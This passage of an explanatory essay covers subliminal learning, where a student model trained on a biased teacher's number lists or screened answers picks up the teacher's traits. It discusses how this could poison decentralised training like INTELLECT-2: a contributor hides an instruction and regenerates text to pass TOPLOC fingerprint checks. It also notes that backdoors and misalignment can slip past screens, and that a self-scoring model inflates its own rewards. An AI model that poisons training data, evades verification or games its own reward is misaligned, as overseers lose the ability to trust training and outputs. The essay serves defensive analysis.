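Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

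*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains this in terms of the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's preference for cats corresponds to raising the first by 0.1. Training on the number lists raises the student's first weight by 0.02 and its second by 0.05. This moves the student closer to the teacher, reducing the squared distance between them from 0.0100 to 0.0089, even though most of the change is in the second weight, which is unrelated to the preference for cats.

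The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start as the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student shared a starting model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's favored animal more than any control did, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the original models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among those students was 0.8 points.

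Researchers disagree about the other conditions. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty prompt. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of training with adapters.

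Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They adjusted the learning rate for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible adapter chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But full training also passed on the trait when there was much more data, and Tang and colleagues found the effect without adapters too. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, although networks that exchange small ones may be particularly exposed to it.

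Feng and colleagues also found that penalties for large weight changes made the effect stronger. A network that keeps changes small as a precaution could therefore make this problem worse.

Screening the data more carefully may not be enough. In a related method, the teacher answers ordinary questions while favouring something such as the United Kingdom. A judge model instructed to look for this preference removes answers with even subtle signs of it, but a student trained on the remaining answers still acquires it. Feng and colleagues note that the screening was imperfect, since people and other models can often find traces of the preference in the remaining text. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites evidence that misaligned behaviour can also spread through subliminal learning. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model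 misaligned.

Contributors to a run like INTELLECT-2 use copies of the model being trained, and traits spread most easily between copies of the same model. A malicious contributor could give its copy a hidden instruction, generate correct answers, and then run the finished text through the model again without the instruction to get a valid TOPLOC fingerprint. Most of the tokens would still look likely without the instruction, so the sampling check might miss them too. Fixing the random numbers used in sampling, as DiFR does, would make this attack much harder.

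Nobody has shown that this attack works in an open network. In the basic experiments, all of the student's training data came from the biased teacher, while a contributor would usually supply only a small part.

### What the network gives up

Checking answers is easier than checking updates, but this design works only for some kinds of training. The model must already get some answers right, so the design can't replace pretraining. INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model that another team had trained.

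The reward program also has to recognise a good answer. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note that many important tasks are only partly checkable because they have several requirements or no single right answer. They break such tasks into checklists that a model can score. But when a model scored its own answers, its scores became too generous and the rewards rose without justification unless extra safeguards kept the scoring stable.

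Training only on checkable tasks can make a model worse at others. Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-2 only on mathematics and coding, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. They think the limited range of training tasks probably caused the drop.

The network also has to trust whoever calculates the update. A dishonest trainer could add a backdoor just as Dave did, and checks on the contributors' answers wouldn't reveal it. But there is only one trainer, and people know who it is. If it published the accepted answers, its settings and its starting weights, others could repeat the training and compare the results. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2, they would need their own training cluster and a way to make their arithmetic match the trainer's.
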